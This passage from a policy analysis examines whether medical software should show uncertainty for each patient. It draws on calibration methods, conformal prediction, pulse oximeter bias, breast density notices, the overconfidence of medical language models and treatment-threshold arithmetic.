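The comparison works better for software that measures something visible. A program that estimates the volume of a bleed on a brain scan, for instance, can be tested on artificial objects of known volume or against careful measurements by experts. Its developers could estimate its error much as a laboratory does, and an interval beside the volume would have a clear meaning. If a program instead uses the scan to predict whether the patient will walk again, its developers cannot check the prediction until the outcome is known.

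Some laboratory rules would suit even predictive software. CLIA requires each laboratory to confirm a test's performance on its own premises, and a similar rule could require hospitals to check a sepsis score on their own past patients before doctors start using it. ISO 15189 requires laboratories to document why an uncertainty cannot be estimated. This rule would also be useful for software, because a manufacturer without a sound method could admit this instead of inventing a number. Laboratories also withhold results when their controls fail, which resembles selective prediction, except that a failed control stops a whole batch of results rather than just one.

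### Breast density notices

Dense breast tissue and tumours both look white on a mammogram, so mammography misses more cancers in women with dense breasts. In 2009, Connecticut passed the first American law requiring clinics to tell women about this, and many other states followed with their own wording. Since 10 September 2024, an FDA rule has required clinics nationwide to tell every woman who has a mammogram whether her breast tissue is dense. If it is, they must also tell her that dense tissue makes cancer harder to find and raises the risk of developing it, that other imaging tests may help some people, and that she should discuss her situation with her healthcare provider.

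The notice works somewhat like a "low confidence" label beside a software output. It comes with the individual result, applies only to some patients, and gives no number. Evidence from the state laws suggests that its effect depends on what it tells people to do. *Association of State Dense Breast Notification Laws With Supplemental Testing and Cancer Detection After Screening Mammography* (Busch et al., 2019) used 1.4 million mammograms from 2014 and 2015 among privately insured women aged 40 to 59 to compare states that introduced notices in those years with states that had none.

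Where the law required the notice to mention the possible benefits of further screening, clinics did 10.5 more ultrasound scans and found 0.37 more cancers per 1,000 mammograms, or about 28 extra scans for each extra cancer. Notices that did not have to mention further screening had no detectable effect on either figure. The states that chose the fuller wording may have differed in other ways, and finding more cancers does not necessarily save lives, since some would never have caused harm. Still, the result suggests that software displaying "low confidence" may have little effect unless it also tells the doctor what could be done next.

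The evidence on understanding is less encouraging. Nickel and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with about 2,400 women with dense breasts in Queensland's public screening programme. Women who received a notice were more anxious and more confused than those who did not. They felt no better informed to make decisions about their breast health, but were more likely to intend to see their general practitioner. Neither study tested the national American wording, so its effects may differ.

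Breast density notices also differ from software disclosures in ways that limit the comparison. They go to patients, who have less training than doctors but more time to read. The reason for the uncertainty is well understood, and an ultrasound or magnetic resonance scan can often find a cancer that the mammogram missed. A doctor who sees an uncertain sepsis score may have no such test and still has to decide whether to give antibiotics. Nearly half of women over 40 who have mammograms have dense breast tissue. If software marked half its outputs as uncertain, doctors might soon stop noticing the label.

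### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter shines light through the finger to estimate what percentage of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. The screen shows this estimate as one number. The manufacturer's accuracy figure is in the labelling, and European rules require measuring devices to state their accuracy there. FDA has told the public that when an oximeter it has cleared reads 90%, the true value is generally between 86% and 94%.

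That range is an average across the people in the accuracy tests, and it does not hold equally well for everyone. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light, and researchers had reported larger errors in Black patients as early as 1990. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken from hospital patients within ten minutes. When the oximeter read 92% to 96%, which many doctors would find reassuring, the blood sample showed a dangerously low level, below 88%, in 11.7% of cases among Black patients and 3.6% among white patients. The study used recorded race, not measured skin colour, and its patients were ill enough to need arterial blood samples, so the percentages may not apply to healthier people. But a second group of patients from many hospitals showed a similar difference.

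Showing the accuracy figure on the screen instead of in the labelling would not have solved this problem. With a margin of four points either way, a reading of 94% would have appeared as 90% to 98%. For a patient whose true level was 87%, both the reading and the range would have been wrong, and the range might have made the doctor more confident that the patient was safe. The device tended to read too high for these patients, and adding an interval cannot correct that, just as it cannot correct a badly calibrated risk estimate.

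FDA's response concentrates on better testing. Its 2013 guidance recommended accuracy tests on at least 10 volunteers, including at least two with dark skin. Its January 2025 draft guidance recommends more informative labelling and tests on at least 150 participants with a wide range of skin tones, so that manufacturers can find out whether the error differs between groups. The draft covers oximeters for medical use, not those sold for general wellness. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that FDA ranks completing the draft among its second-tier priorities for fiscal 2027, below the guidance on AI-enabled devices.

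Uncertainty should be easier to disclose accurately for oximeters than for predictive software. A blood sample gives the right answer within minutes, and the main source of the unequal error is a single physical property that researchers can measure. A sepsis score might be unreliable in older patients with kidney disease who are missing a lactate result, and nobody would know in advance to look for that combination. Its developers would need a large and varied group of patients to discover the problem. Until then, an uncertainty figure on the screen could be as misleading for patients with that combination as the oximeter's margin of four points.

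## Whether software can state its own uncertainty accurately

Developers can calculate uncertainty in several ways, so figures that look alike can mean different things. "80% confident" might mean that the model assigned its answer a probability of 80%, that it gave the same answer in 80% of repeated runs, or that a language model produced the number 80 when asked how sure it was. Developers can usually make these figures accurate on average for patients like those in their own data, but the figures are much less dependable for small groups of patients, in other hospitals and in later years.

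### The model's own probability

A model that chooses between answers usually calculates a probability for each. A program that reads scans might give "tumour" 0.9 and "no tumour" 0.1, and display the 0.9 as its confidence score. The score requires no extra computation, but it may be badly calibrated.

Developers can recalibrate a model's confidence scores after training it. They run the model on patients with known diagnoses, compare its scores with how often its answers were right, and fit a curve that converts each score into the matching accuracy rate. If answers with a score of 0.9 were right only 70% of the time, the software then displays 70%. Platt scaling, a common method, fits a smooth S-shaped curve. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down, which is more flexible but needs more data.

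Recalibration changes a model's confidence scores but not their order. If the model gave a wrong answer 0.95 and a right answer 0.80, the wrong one will still have the higher score after Platt scaling. Recalibrated scores can therefore be accurate on average and still do little to help a doctor identify the wrong answers.

### Disagreement among models

Another approach is to build the model many times and see how much the prediction for one patient changes. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (Riley, Pate and colleagues, 2023) describes how to do this with a method called bootstrapping. The developers draw 500 patients at random from a dataset of 500, allowing repeats, so some patients appear several times and others not at all. They build a new model from this sample exactly as they built the original, and use it to predict the risk of every patient in the original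 dataset. They repeat these steps at least 200 times. The middle 95% of a patient's predictions gives the interval for that patient.

They applied these steps to the large and small heart attack models described earlier. The small model had a slightly higher area under the curve, at 0.82 against 0.80. But when it estimated a patient's risk of death at 20%, its bootstrap versions gave that patient anything from about 0% to 80%. For the large model, the range was 15% to 25%. The area under the curve hardly revealed this variation, because it stayed between 0.77 and 0.82 in 95% of the small model's versions. With a treatment cut-off of 10%, some patients whose risk the small model estimated at 20% had a 15% to 20% chance of falling below the cut-off in another version.

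The method works with any kind of model, but the result depends on how much of the development process the developers repeat. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* recounts an early study by Altman and Andersen that found bootstrap intervals to be markedly wider than intervals calculated from the finished model alone. The narrower intervals don't account for the possibility that another sample would have led to a different choice of variables. If a rule required only "an interval", a manufacturer could comply with the narrower one. A practical obstacle is that most models, as Riley and colleagues point out, let users calculate only a single estimate, so a product that displayed intervals would need to include further information, such as all 1,000 bootstrap models.

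Rebuilding a large neural network hundreds of times takes a lot of computation, so developers often use methods that need less. In a deep ensemble, they train several networks, usually from different random starting points, and measure how much the predictions differ. An estimate is fairly stable if five networks' predictions of a patient's risk fall between 78% and 82%, but not if they range from 30% to 90%. Monte Carlo dropout uses a single network. The software runs it repeatedly on the same patient, each time with a different random selection of its internal units switched off, and measures how much the results vary. Both methods can miss errors that come from the training data, because those errors may affect every network or run in the same way.

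Specialized methods for estimating uncertainty, such as Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, do not reliably beat the model's own probability. Wang and colleagues tested several methods on data from a long-running health study in Singapore. They measured the correlation between each method's uncertainty and the size of the prediction error, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. For lung cancer, entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability across the possible answers, scored 0.68, compared with 0.30 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.18 for deep ensembles. For colorectal cancer, entropy scored 0.70 and deep ensembles scored −0.26, meaning the ensembles tended to give higher uncertainty where the error was smaller. The researchers' own method scored 0.69 for lung cancer and 0.60 for colorectal cancer.

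The ensemble results varied widely, and fewer than 3% of the participants had either cancer, so the ranking might change with a more common disease. But *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) also used single networks, because earlier comparisons had found that more elaborate methods did not consistently do better. A regulator therefore has little reason to prescribe one method, or to accept an uncertainty figure because it comes from a sophisticated method.

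### Unfamiliar inputs

Some software estimates how much a patient differs from those in the training data. Wang and colleagues' method compresses a patient's data, reconstructs it, and measures the error. A program trained on similar patients can usually reconstruct the data well, so a large error suggests that the patient is unfamiliar.

To test methods for detecting unfamiliar images, researchers trained a model on retinal scans, then added 1,000 chest X-rays and retinal scans showing diseases that were absent from the training data. They did the same with a model for blood cells, adding bone marrow cells and chest X-rays. They report that their method separated familiar from unfamiliar images between 11% and 97% better than deep ensembles did. The chest X-rays are an easy test, and a hospital is unlikely to send one to a retinal program. A new retinal disease is a more realistic test.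 For a sepsis score, the difficult case might be a patient whose blood results are each ordinary but rarely occur together.

Software can also be right about an unfamiliar case, since a strange-looking scan may show an obvious tumour. A measure of unfamiliarity could still justify a warning such as "few similar patients in the training data".

### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of a single answer with a score. It is attractive to a regulator because it comes with a mathematical guarantee about how often the set contains the correct answer, whatever model produced the probabilities.

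Suppose the developers of a sepsis program want sets that are right at least 90% of the time. They take 99 patients whose diagnoses they know and whose records they did not use to build the model. For each patient, they calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. If a patient had sepsis and the model gave sepsis 70%, the result is 0.30. They sort the 99 results from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the limit. (The general rule is to take result number (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, where n is the number of patients.)

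If the limit is 0.65, the set for a new patient includes every answer with a probability of at least 35%. For a patient with an 80% probability of sepsis, the set is "sepsis". For a patient with a 60% probability, the set is "sepsis or no sepsis", because "no sepsis" has a probability of 40%. On average, the sets will contain the correct answer for at least 90% of new patients if those patients come from the same population as the 99.

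The guarantee applies only to the average across all patients. For example, a group of 1,000 patients might include 900 from a common group and 100 from a rare one. If the sets contain the correct answer for 92.2% of the common group and 70% of the rare group, they are right for about 830 and 70 patients respectively. That total of 900 meets the 90% guarantee, even though the sets are wrong for 30% of the rare group.

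This happens with real data, and the group that falls below the target may be the most important one. Mehrtens and colleagues applied the method to photographs of seven skin conditions. The sets met the target overall, but they included the correct diagnosis too rarely for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and more often than necessary for ordinary moles.

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which models predicted deaths in hospital from 106,488 intensive care records at 82 hospitals. With one type of model, the prediction sets contained the true outcome for 89.5% of all patients, close to the 90% target, but for only 16.1% of those who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so the sets could nearly reach the target by being right about the survivors.

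The researchers then multiplied every patient's predicted odds of death by four and set the limit again. This did not change which patients the model ranked as most at risk, but the sets now contained the true outcome for 59.3% of those who died. When the researchers divided the odds by four instead, that share was 2.4%. Overall coverage, the share of all sets that contained the true outcome, stayed between 89.4% and 89.6%. A regulator who checked only overall coverage would have had no reason to prefer one version to another.

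Developers can fix this by setting separate limits for different groups, but the sets may become too large to be useful. When You and colleagues calibrated by both outcome and predicted risk, coverage among patients who died rose to 90.8%, but 63.7% of all patients got the set "survival or death", which gives a doctor no information about what will happen. Mehrtens and colleagues note that when there are only two answers, software could reach 90% coverage by giving both answers to 90% of patients and a single wrong answer to everyone else. A coverage requirement would therefore need a limit on how often the set may contain every answer.

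Separate limits also need enough patients in each group. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) forecast markers of Alzheimer's disease up to four years ahead in two cohorts, of 400 and 658 people. They examined high-risk groups in 68 combinations of cohort, patient characteristic, model and target, and a standard method fell short in 57. With a single limit for everyone and a 90% target, coverage was 82.5% for patients with more severe symptoms in one cohort. With separate limits and a 95% target, coverage was only 58% for people with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's.

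Separate limits fail when a group has too few calibration patients. With n patients, the most cautious limit the data can support is the largest error among them. A new patient has a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding it, so coverage cannot be higher than n/(n + 1). A 90% target therefore needs at least 9 calibration patients in the group, and a 95% target needs at least 19. A developer who wanted separate limits for every combination of age, sex, ethnicity and diagnosis would soon have groups too small to meet these minimums. An alternative is to calibrate on the patients most similar to each new one, but *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports that this often produced much larger prediction sets and that the results varied more with how the data were divided.

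### Language models

A language model can produce any number of differently worded answers, so its developers need other ways to measure its confidence. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang sort these methods into three groups in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026). The software can use the probability the model assigned to each word, ask the model to state its confidence, or generate several answers and measure how closely they agree in meaning. Word probabilities can mislead, because a low probability may only mean that the model could have chosen a synonym.

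A model's stated confidence is the easiest measure of its uncertainty to obtain. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) notes that it requires no access to the model's internals, which matters to a company that builds a clinical product on another company's system, but warns that it is poorly calibrated without further training. Outside medicine, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

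Agreement among repeated answers is usually better calibrated, but it can also be far too high. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that accept both pictures and text. They used questions about medical images from three public collections, such as which organ an image showed or whether it contained an abnormality. The researchers generated 20 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the level of agreement as the confidence score. The table shows five of the eight models, with their size in billions of parameters.

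| Model | Size | Correct answers | Average confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 2 | 56.2% | 86.0% | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 32 | 65.1% | 95.4% | 30.4 |
| InternVL3 | 8 | 61.8% | 81.1% | 19.2 |
| InternVL3 | 38 | 54.9% | 76.7% | 21.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 34 | 47.2% | 75.1% | 27.9 |

All eight models were overconfident, by 19 to 34 points. The larger Qwen model answered more questions correctly than the smallest, but its confidence was higher by the same amount. These were open models of moderate size answering benchmark questions, so the gaps may differ for the largest commercial systems or for questions that doctors ask in practice. The pattern does show why agreement among a model's answers doesn't prove them correct, since a model that has learned something false can repeat it 20 times. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*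 (2026) asked each question in two wordings and counted matching answers as consistent even if both were wrong.

Byun and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence. Changing the instructions, such as by asking for step-by-step reasoning, did not consistently help, but Platt scaling did. On open-ended questions, it reduced the medium-sized models' average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 42 points to 4, or to 10 on a stricter measure that compares groups with equal numbers of answers.

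Recalibration did not make the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. On yes-or-no questions, the stated confidence of the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3 model scored 0.52, barely better than chance, before and after Platt scaling. Agreement among its answers scored 0.66. For the Qwen model of the same size, stated confidence did slightly better than agreement, at 0.60 against 0.55, so neither method is clearly the one to require. Adding a test of whether the answer depended on the image raised the area under the curve by an average of 0.053 across the eight models, with most of the gain on open-ended questions.

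### Other hospitals and later years

Recalibration and conformal prediction both assume that future patients will resemble the ones used to set them up. Suppose a developer calibrates a sepsis score in a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, then sells it to a hospital where 20% do. Even if patients with sepsis look the same in both hospitals, and so do patients without it, a displayed risk of 12% should be about 23% in the second hospital. The software cannot correct this unless someone gives it the new rate.

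Mehrtens and colleagues tested what happens when software moves to a new clinic, using microscope images of tissue from five clinics. They trained networks to detect tumours in images from three of the clinics. Conformal prediction reached its target coverage on new images from those three, but not on images from the other two. Setting the limit again with 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the coverage, but this would have to be repeated with newly labelled images at each new site. Coverage also failed when the researchers changed only the proportion of images that showed a tumour.

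Calibration can deteriorate with time as well as with distance. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes a study that followed seven models of acute kidney injury for nine years. The models remained about as good at ranking patients by risk, but their calibration deteriorated as the rate of kidney injury and its relationship to the predictors changed. A hospital that monitored only the area under the curve, which measures ranking, would have missed this deterioration.

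*Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) found a similar problem in heart transplantation. The researchers developed models from patients treated between 2000 and 2016 and tested them on patients from 2020 to 2022. For every 100 deaths the models predicted within a year, 64 to 92 occurred, probably because care had improved. An existing model, IMPACT, also had a calibration slope of 0.60. The ideal is 1, and a lower value means the model exaggerates differences in risk between patients.

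The loss of calibration is not always serious. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) found that, in British primary care, a cardiovascular risk model came to overestimate risk slightly over the years. Nobody can tell in advance which products will drift badly. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) therefore argues that evidence about a model should show how its calibration changes over time, including how long any bad periods last, instead of giving a single calibration curve from one study.

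### Whether a regulator could require proof

These results support an objection to mandatory disclosure. If every product had to display an uncertainty figure, many manufacturers would display a poor one, and official backing could make it look more trustworthy than no figure. The result would be false precision, such as a narrow interval around the breast cancer model's inaccurate estimate.

The same criticism applies to a risk figure without an interval, which also looks precise and may be wrong. Regulators could also require manufacturers to prove that their figures are calibrated in patients whose data the developers did not use, from hospitals not involved in development. This would answer much of the objection, but many studies collect too little data to provide that proof.

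Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, show that a small study can be misleading. They simulated studies of a model, assumed to be perfectly calibrated, that predicts whether patients admitted with covid-19 will deteriorate. With 100 patients per study, the observed rate of deterioration among those given a 90% risk ranged from about 60% to 100%. In a study that small, a well-calibrated model could appear poorly calibrated by chance, or the reverse. The table shows how much the observed rates varied between larger simulated studies, for most levels of predicted risk.

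| Patients | Patients who deteriorated | Spread in observed rates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 20 to 25 |
| 466 | 200 | 15 to 20 |
| 949 | 408 | 5 to 15 |
| 2,137 | 918 | 5 to 10 |

Researchers have often used 100 or 200 events as a rule of thumb. Riley and colleagues recommend 949 patients for this model and consider the further gain from 2,137 hard to justify. The number needed varies by product and rises when the patients' risks are more alike. For comparison, ImmunoScore's validation study had 698 patients, of whom 151 had sepsis.

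Proving that the software's stated uncertainty is accurate for a subgroup requires many more patients. For the same precision in a group that makes up 5% of patients and has a similar range of risks, an ordinary sample would need about 19,000 patients to include 949 from the group. Manufacturers could reduce the total by recruiting more people from that group. Conformal sets pose the same difficulty. As in the earlier sensitivity example, a result of 90 out of 100 has an interval of about 83% to 94%. Narrowing this to two percentage points either way would require about 860 patients from the group. If the group is patients who die, and one in ten patients dies, the study would need about 8,600 patients in all.

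How precisely a model can estimate a patient's risk also depends on the data used to build it. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, calculated how wide the intervals around individual risks would be for a given number of patients. For a model that predicts foot ulcers in people with diabetes, the standard advice is to use at least 453 patients. To keep every patient's interval within 10 percentage points, the developers would need 9,126, mainly because one combination of symptoms is rare. The smaller number may still be enough if the intervals are far from the risk at which doctors would act.

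They also examined a model of acute kidney injury developed from 795 intensive care patients, with ethnicity among its predictors. The average interval was 13 points wide for white patients and 35 for Asian patients, who made up only 2% of the data. When the researchers left ethnicity out and used a sample of 511, the average was 17 points for both groups. The interval for Asian patients narrowed without any more information about them, because leaving out ethnicity meant treating the same predictors as the same risk for everyone. The intervals did not allow for the possibility that this was wrong. A regulator who compared only interval widths could therefore reward a manufacturer for leaving out a relevant variable, which is a reason to ask for the observed outcomes in each group as well.

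Mehrtens and colleagues ask whether developers with that much extra data should use it to improve the model instead. For a rare disease, developers may have to choose. If they improve the model, a regulator could accept a warning in place of an uncertainty figure for patients with that disease.

A regulator can check confidence scores and conformal sets against the eventual diagnoses, but it cannot check an interval around one patient's risk of death in this way. The patient either dies or survives, and either outcome is consistent with any risk in the interval. But developers can test the method that produces the intervals on simulated patients whose true risks they set, and a regulator could ask for the results.

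## When a stated uncertainty should change a decision

Even an accurate uncertainty figure helps a doctor only if it could change what the doctor does. According to decision theory, if a risk is calibrated and the doctor must either treat now or not treat at all, an interval around the risk should not change the choice. The interval can matter if the doctor has another option, such as ordering a test, or has information that the software lacks.

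### The treatment threshold

Suppose treating a patient who has sepsis gains 9 units of benefit, and treating a patient who does not have it loses 1 unit through side effects. The units could be weeks of healthy life or any other measure that covers both effects. If the risk of sepsis is p, treatment gains 9 × p and loses 1 × (1 − p) on average. These are equal when p is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, so the doctor should treat when the risk is above 10%.

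At a risk of 12%, the expected gain from treatment is 0.12 × 9 − 0.88 × 1 = 0.20 units. Treatment is the right choice even though 88% of such patients do not have sepsis. For this reason, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* against judging decisions by their outcomes. A doctor who acts on a likely melanoma has not made a mistake if the patient turns out to have psoriasis.

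### An interval that changes nothing, and one that does

Now suppose the patient's lactate result is missing. Half of patients with this record have normal lactate and a 4% risk of sepsis, and the other half have high lactate and a 20% risk, so the average is still 12%. The table shows the expected gain in units.

| What the doctor does | If the risk is 4% | If the risk is 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
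| Does not treat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treats now | −0.60 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Measures lactate, then decides | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A doctor who has to decide immediately should treat, because the average gain is still 0.20. Seeing "12% (4% to 20%)" on the screen would be no reason to do otherwise, and it might even do harm. Researchers often regard a finding as unproven if its interval includes "no effect", and a doctor with the same habit might withhold treatment because part of the interval is below 10%. Among 1,000 such patients, this would spare 880 people the side effects, but the 120 with sepsis would lose 1,080 units, for a net loss of 200.

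If the laboratory can measure lactate first, the doctor can treat only the patients at 20% risk. The average gain is then 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.50, so the test is worth doing if its cost, discomfort and delay total less than 0.30 units. If the two possible risks had been 11% and 13%, the test would have been worth nothing, because the doctor would treat either way. The software would display 12% for either pair of risks, and only the interval would show the doctor that the lactate result might matter.

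The interval might be wide, though, because the developers had data on few patients of this kind. In that case, a larger study could show whether the risk was 4% or 20%, but no test on the patient could. In a hospital with 1,000 such patients a year, the answer would be worth up to 300 units a year, as much as treating about 33 people with sepsis. That is a good reason to put the interval in the labelling, where developers, regulators and hospitals can read it and act on it. If it appeared on the screen, a doctor might order tests that could not resolve the uncertainty.

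Testing can also be useful when the interval is narrow. Even if the risk were known to be exactly 12%, a perfect test for sepsis would let the doctor treat only those who had it. The average gain would be 0.12 × 9 = 1.08, so the test would be worth up to 0.88 units.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for tests that make mistakes. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test in between. For a sepsis test with 90% sensitivity and specificity and a burden of 0.1 units, the thresholds would be about 2% and 44%. An interval from 6% to 21% crosses the treatment threshold of 10% but lies within the range for testing, so the doctor should order the test whether or not the software shows the interval.

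### Waiting, referring and using other information

Waiting for a test result gives the doctor more information but delays treatment. Suppose the lactate result will arrive in an hour, and each patient with sepsis loses 1 of the 9 units of benefit if treatment starts an hour late. Waiting gains 0.5 × (0.20 × 8 − 0.80 × 1) = 0.40 units, which is better than treating immediately. If each patient with sepsis loses 3 units instead, waiting gains 0.20 and has no advantage over treating immediately. The doctor may therefore be right to ignore an uncertainty interval when a disease progresses quickly, even if the same interval would justify waiting with a slower disease.

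Referral is worthwhile if a colleague can resolve the uncertainty and doing so is less of a burden than leaving it unresolved. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) gives the example of a program that locates organs on a scan and encounters a patient whose organs are mirrored. The program's uncertainty should be high, but a radiologist could probably see what was wrong at once. A colleague with only the same incomplete record as the software would add much less.

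The doctor may also have relevant experience. Suppose the software's 12% estimate is based on 100 similar patients, 12 of whom had sepsis, which gives an interval of about 7% to 20%. The doctor has seen 50 comparable patients at this hospital, and 2 had sepsis. The combined risk is 14 out of 150, or 9.3%, which is below the treatment threshold. If the estimate had been based on 1,000 patients, the interval would have been about 10% to 14% and the combined risk 11.6%, which is above the threshold. The doctor needs the interval, or the number of patients behind it, to know how much weight to give the software's estimate.

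Sometimes the extra information is a sign at the bedside. If a sign is half as common in patients with sepsis as in those without it, seeing it halves the odds, and a risk of 12% falls to about 6%. The only software output this calculation needs is the 12%, but the result is valid only if the sign adds information to the measurements the software has already used. A list of those measurements might therefore help more than an interval.

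Hullman and colleagues show that a rational decision-maker needs only a calibrated probability if the software has every relevant fact that the person has. In that case they expect automation to give the best decisions, although a hospital may still want a doctor involved because of liability. If the doctor has relevant information that the software lacks, following a calibrated probability can lead to a worse decision than using that information. Ideally, the probability would stay calibrated after taking the doctor's judgement into account, but developers would need data on doctors' judgements to produce such a probability.

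### When the stated risk is wrong

These calculations assume that the risk is calibrated. If only 8% of the patients assigned a 12% risk have sepsis, treating them loses an average of 0.20 units per patient.

Here the possible size of the calibration error would be more useful to know than an interval around the 12%. If the software's stated risks were never wrong by more than 3 percentage points, treating a patient at a stated risk of 12% could lose at most 0.10 units on average, because the actual risk would be at least 9%. Hullman and colleagues note that a common summary of calibration error sets a loose upper limit on the loss from trusting the probabilities. Calibration error is a property of the software in a population of patients, so it could go in the labelling. If the developers know the direction of the error, they should correct the stated risks instead.

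Uncertainty can also change the best estimate. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The fitted model's usual calculation puts his risk at 5.1%. Averaging over the risks that are plausible given the limited data lowers it to 4.7%, because their distribution is lopsided, so he should decline the biopsy. But the software can do this averaging and display only the 4.7%. The stakes are also small, since the two choices are worth almost the same near the threshold.

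### When people dislike unknown risks

People do not always judge a risk by its average. *Ambiguity preferences for health* describes a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg in which one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Ellsberg expected people to prefer betting on the first urn, whichever colour wins. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion, where ambiguity means that the probabilities are unknown.

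Suppose a patient's risk of sepsis is equally likely to be 2% or 16%, and the threshold for treatment is 10%. A doctor who is neutral about ambiguity would not treat, because the average risk is 9%. A doctor who gave the higher risk a weight of 58% instead of 50% would treat, because the weighted risk would be just over 10%. In this simplified example, the interval changes the decision even though no test is available.

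In theory, uncertainty about a diagnosis makes treatment more attractive to ambiguity-averse doctors, because treatment protects against the possibility that the risk is high (Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt, 2013, *Treatment decisions under ambiguity*). This may surprise a regulator who expects intervals to make doctors more cautious. Uncertainty about whether the treatment will work makes it less attractive to them. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* (Sevim and Felder, 2022) adds the option of a test. When the diagnosis is ambiguous, more ambiguity-averse doctors start testing at a lower risk, but they also start treating without a test at a lower risk, so the theory does not predict whether they will test more overall. An interval beside a sepsis score could increase antibiotic use without improving anybody's estimate of who has sepsis.

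Sevim and Felder report a disagreement about whether ambiguity aversion is a bias or reasonable caution. Showing the interval makes worse decisions more likely if the aversion is a bias, but if it is a reasonable preference, patients who have it need to see the interval to act on it. Caution is easier to defend when many patients share the same error, because the losses will not average out. For example, if a small development sample made the 9% estimate wrong, it is wrong for every similar patient.

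### Arguments for showing uncertainty for each patient

In *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*, Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues argue that a doctor cannot use software's average accuracy to answer a patient who asks, "Are you sure?" They recommend conformal prediction, which would give a list of possible diagnoses for a patient with a headache instead of just "migraine". The doctor would need to gather more information if the list were long, and could be confident in the diagnosis if it were short.

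This argument is partly consistent with the arithmetic, since a long list is most useful to a doctor who can investigate further. But Hullman and colleagues criticise Banerji and colleagues for describing the method's uncertainty as personalised, when its guarantee holds only on average across patients.

The lists also omit the probabilities that a treatment threshold requires. In the earlier conformal prediction example, the set included every answer with a probability of at least 35%. A patient with a 12% risk of sepsis would get the set "no sepsis", although the doctor ought to treat. Banerji and colleagues suggest giving serious conditions extra weight so that they are listed even when less likely. This would help, but someone would have to choose the weights, which should depend on the same benefits and harms as the threshold. A calibrated probability would let the doctor and patient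 weigh those benefits and harms themselves.

They also cite the covid-19 pandemic, when sepsis alert systems produced so many false alarms that some hospitals switched them off. Conformal prediction might not have solved this, because the pandemic changed the patient population.

Kompa and colleagues argue that medical software needs to be able to communicate "I don't know". They compare two patients with estimated heart disease risks of 55% and 65%. When they rebuilt the model on resampled data, the standard deviation of the estimates was 7.6 percentage points for the first patient and 15.3 for the second, so they would flag the second as needing more information. Whether this is sensible depends on the level of risk at which the doctor would treat. Most of the second patient's estimates would lie between roughly 34% and 96%. If the doctor would treat at 10%, nearly all of them are above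 the threshold and the flag adds little. If the threshold is 50%, more information could easily change the decision. Software that flags uncertainty without regard to the threshold will flag many patients whose treatment is not in doubt.

Medical software has been compared to hurricane forecasts, which show a cone of possible paths as well as the most likely landfall. The cone is useful because officials can prepare several towns at once. A doctor deciding whether to give a drug has fewer ways to hedge, though watching the patient more closely may be one.

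In *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) argue more broadly that uncertainty can help people assess fairness, make decisions and decide when to trust a model. For instance, if a breast cancer model's data include few young women, high uncertainty for young women could reveal the gap. This is a good argument for disclosing uncertainty to developers, regulators and hospitals, because they can collect more data or restrict the model's use. A doctor who sees one young patient cannot do either, but could rely more on other evidence.

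Some argue that doctors who treat all outputs alike will follow some bad ones and reject some good ones. Hullman and colleagues reply that such arguments rest on an unstated assumption that the doctor has no relevant information beyond the software's. A doctor who has noticed something that is not in the record may be right to override even a high-confidence output.

Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that showing uncertainty can reduce trust. In their hypothetical example, the 95% intervals around a predicted cancer stage are so wide that doctors always override the model. They suggest that the interquartile range, which covers only the middle half of the predictions, might have been better. That range would look more precise only because it left out more of the possibilities. A manufacturer could use the same reasoning to make a poor model look reliable, so a disclosure rule would have to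 specify what percentage of the predictions the interval must cover.

Some people want to know how uncertain a prediction is even if it wouldn't change a decision. Riley and colleagues quote a member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a cancer that usually starts in bone, who considered it "ethically mandatory" to make patients aware of a model's uncertainty. A consultant had given this person's relative a 70% chance of survival without saying how reliable the figure was. The same person asked whether the uncertainty matters if there is only one treatment, and left that for each patient to decide. This is a stronger argument for making an interval available to patients who ask than for putting one on every screen.

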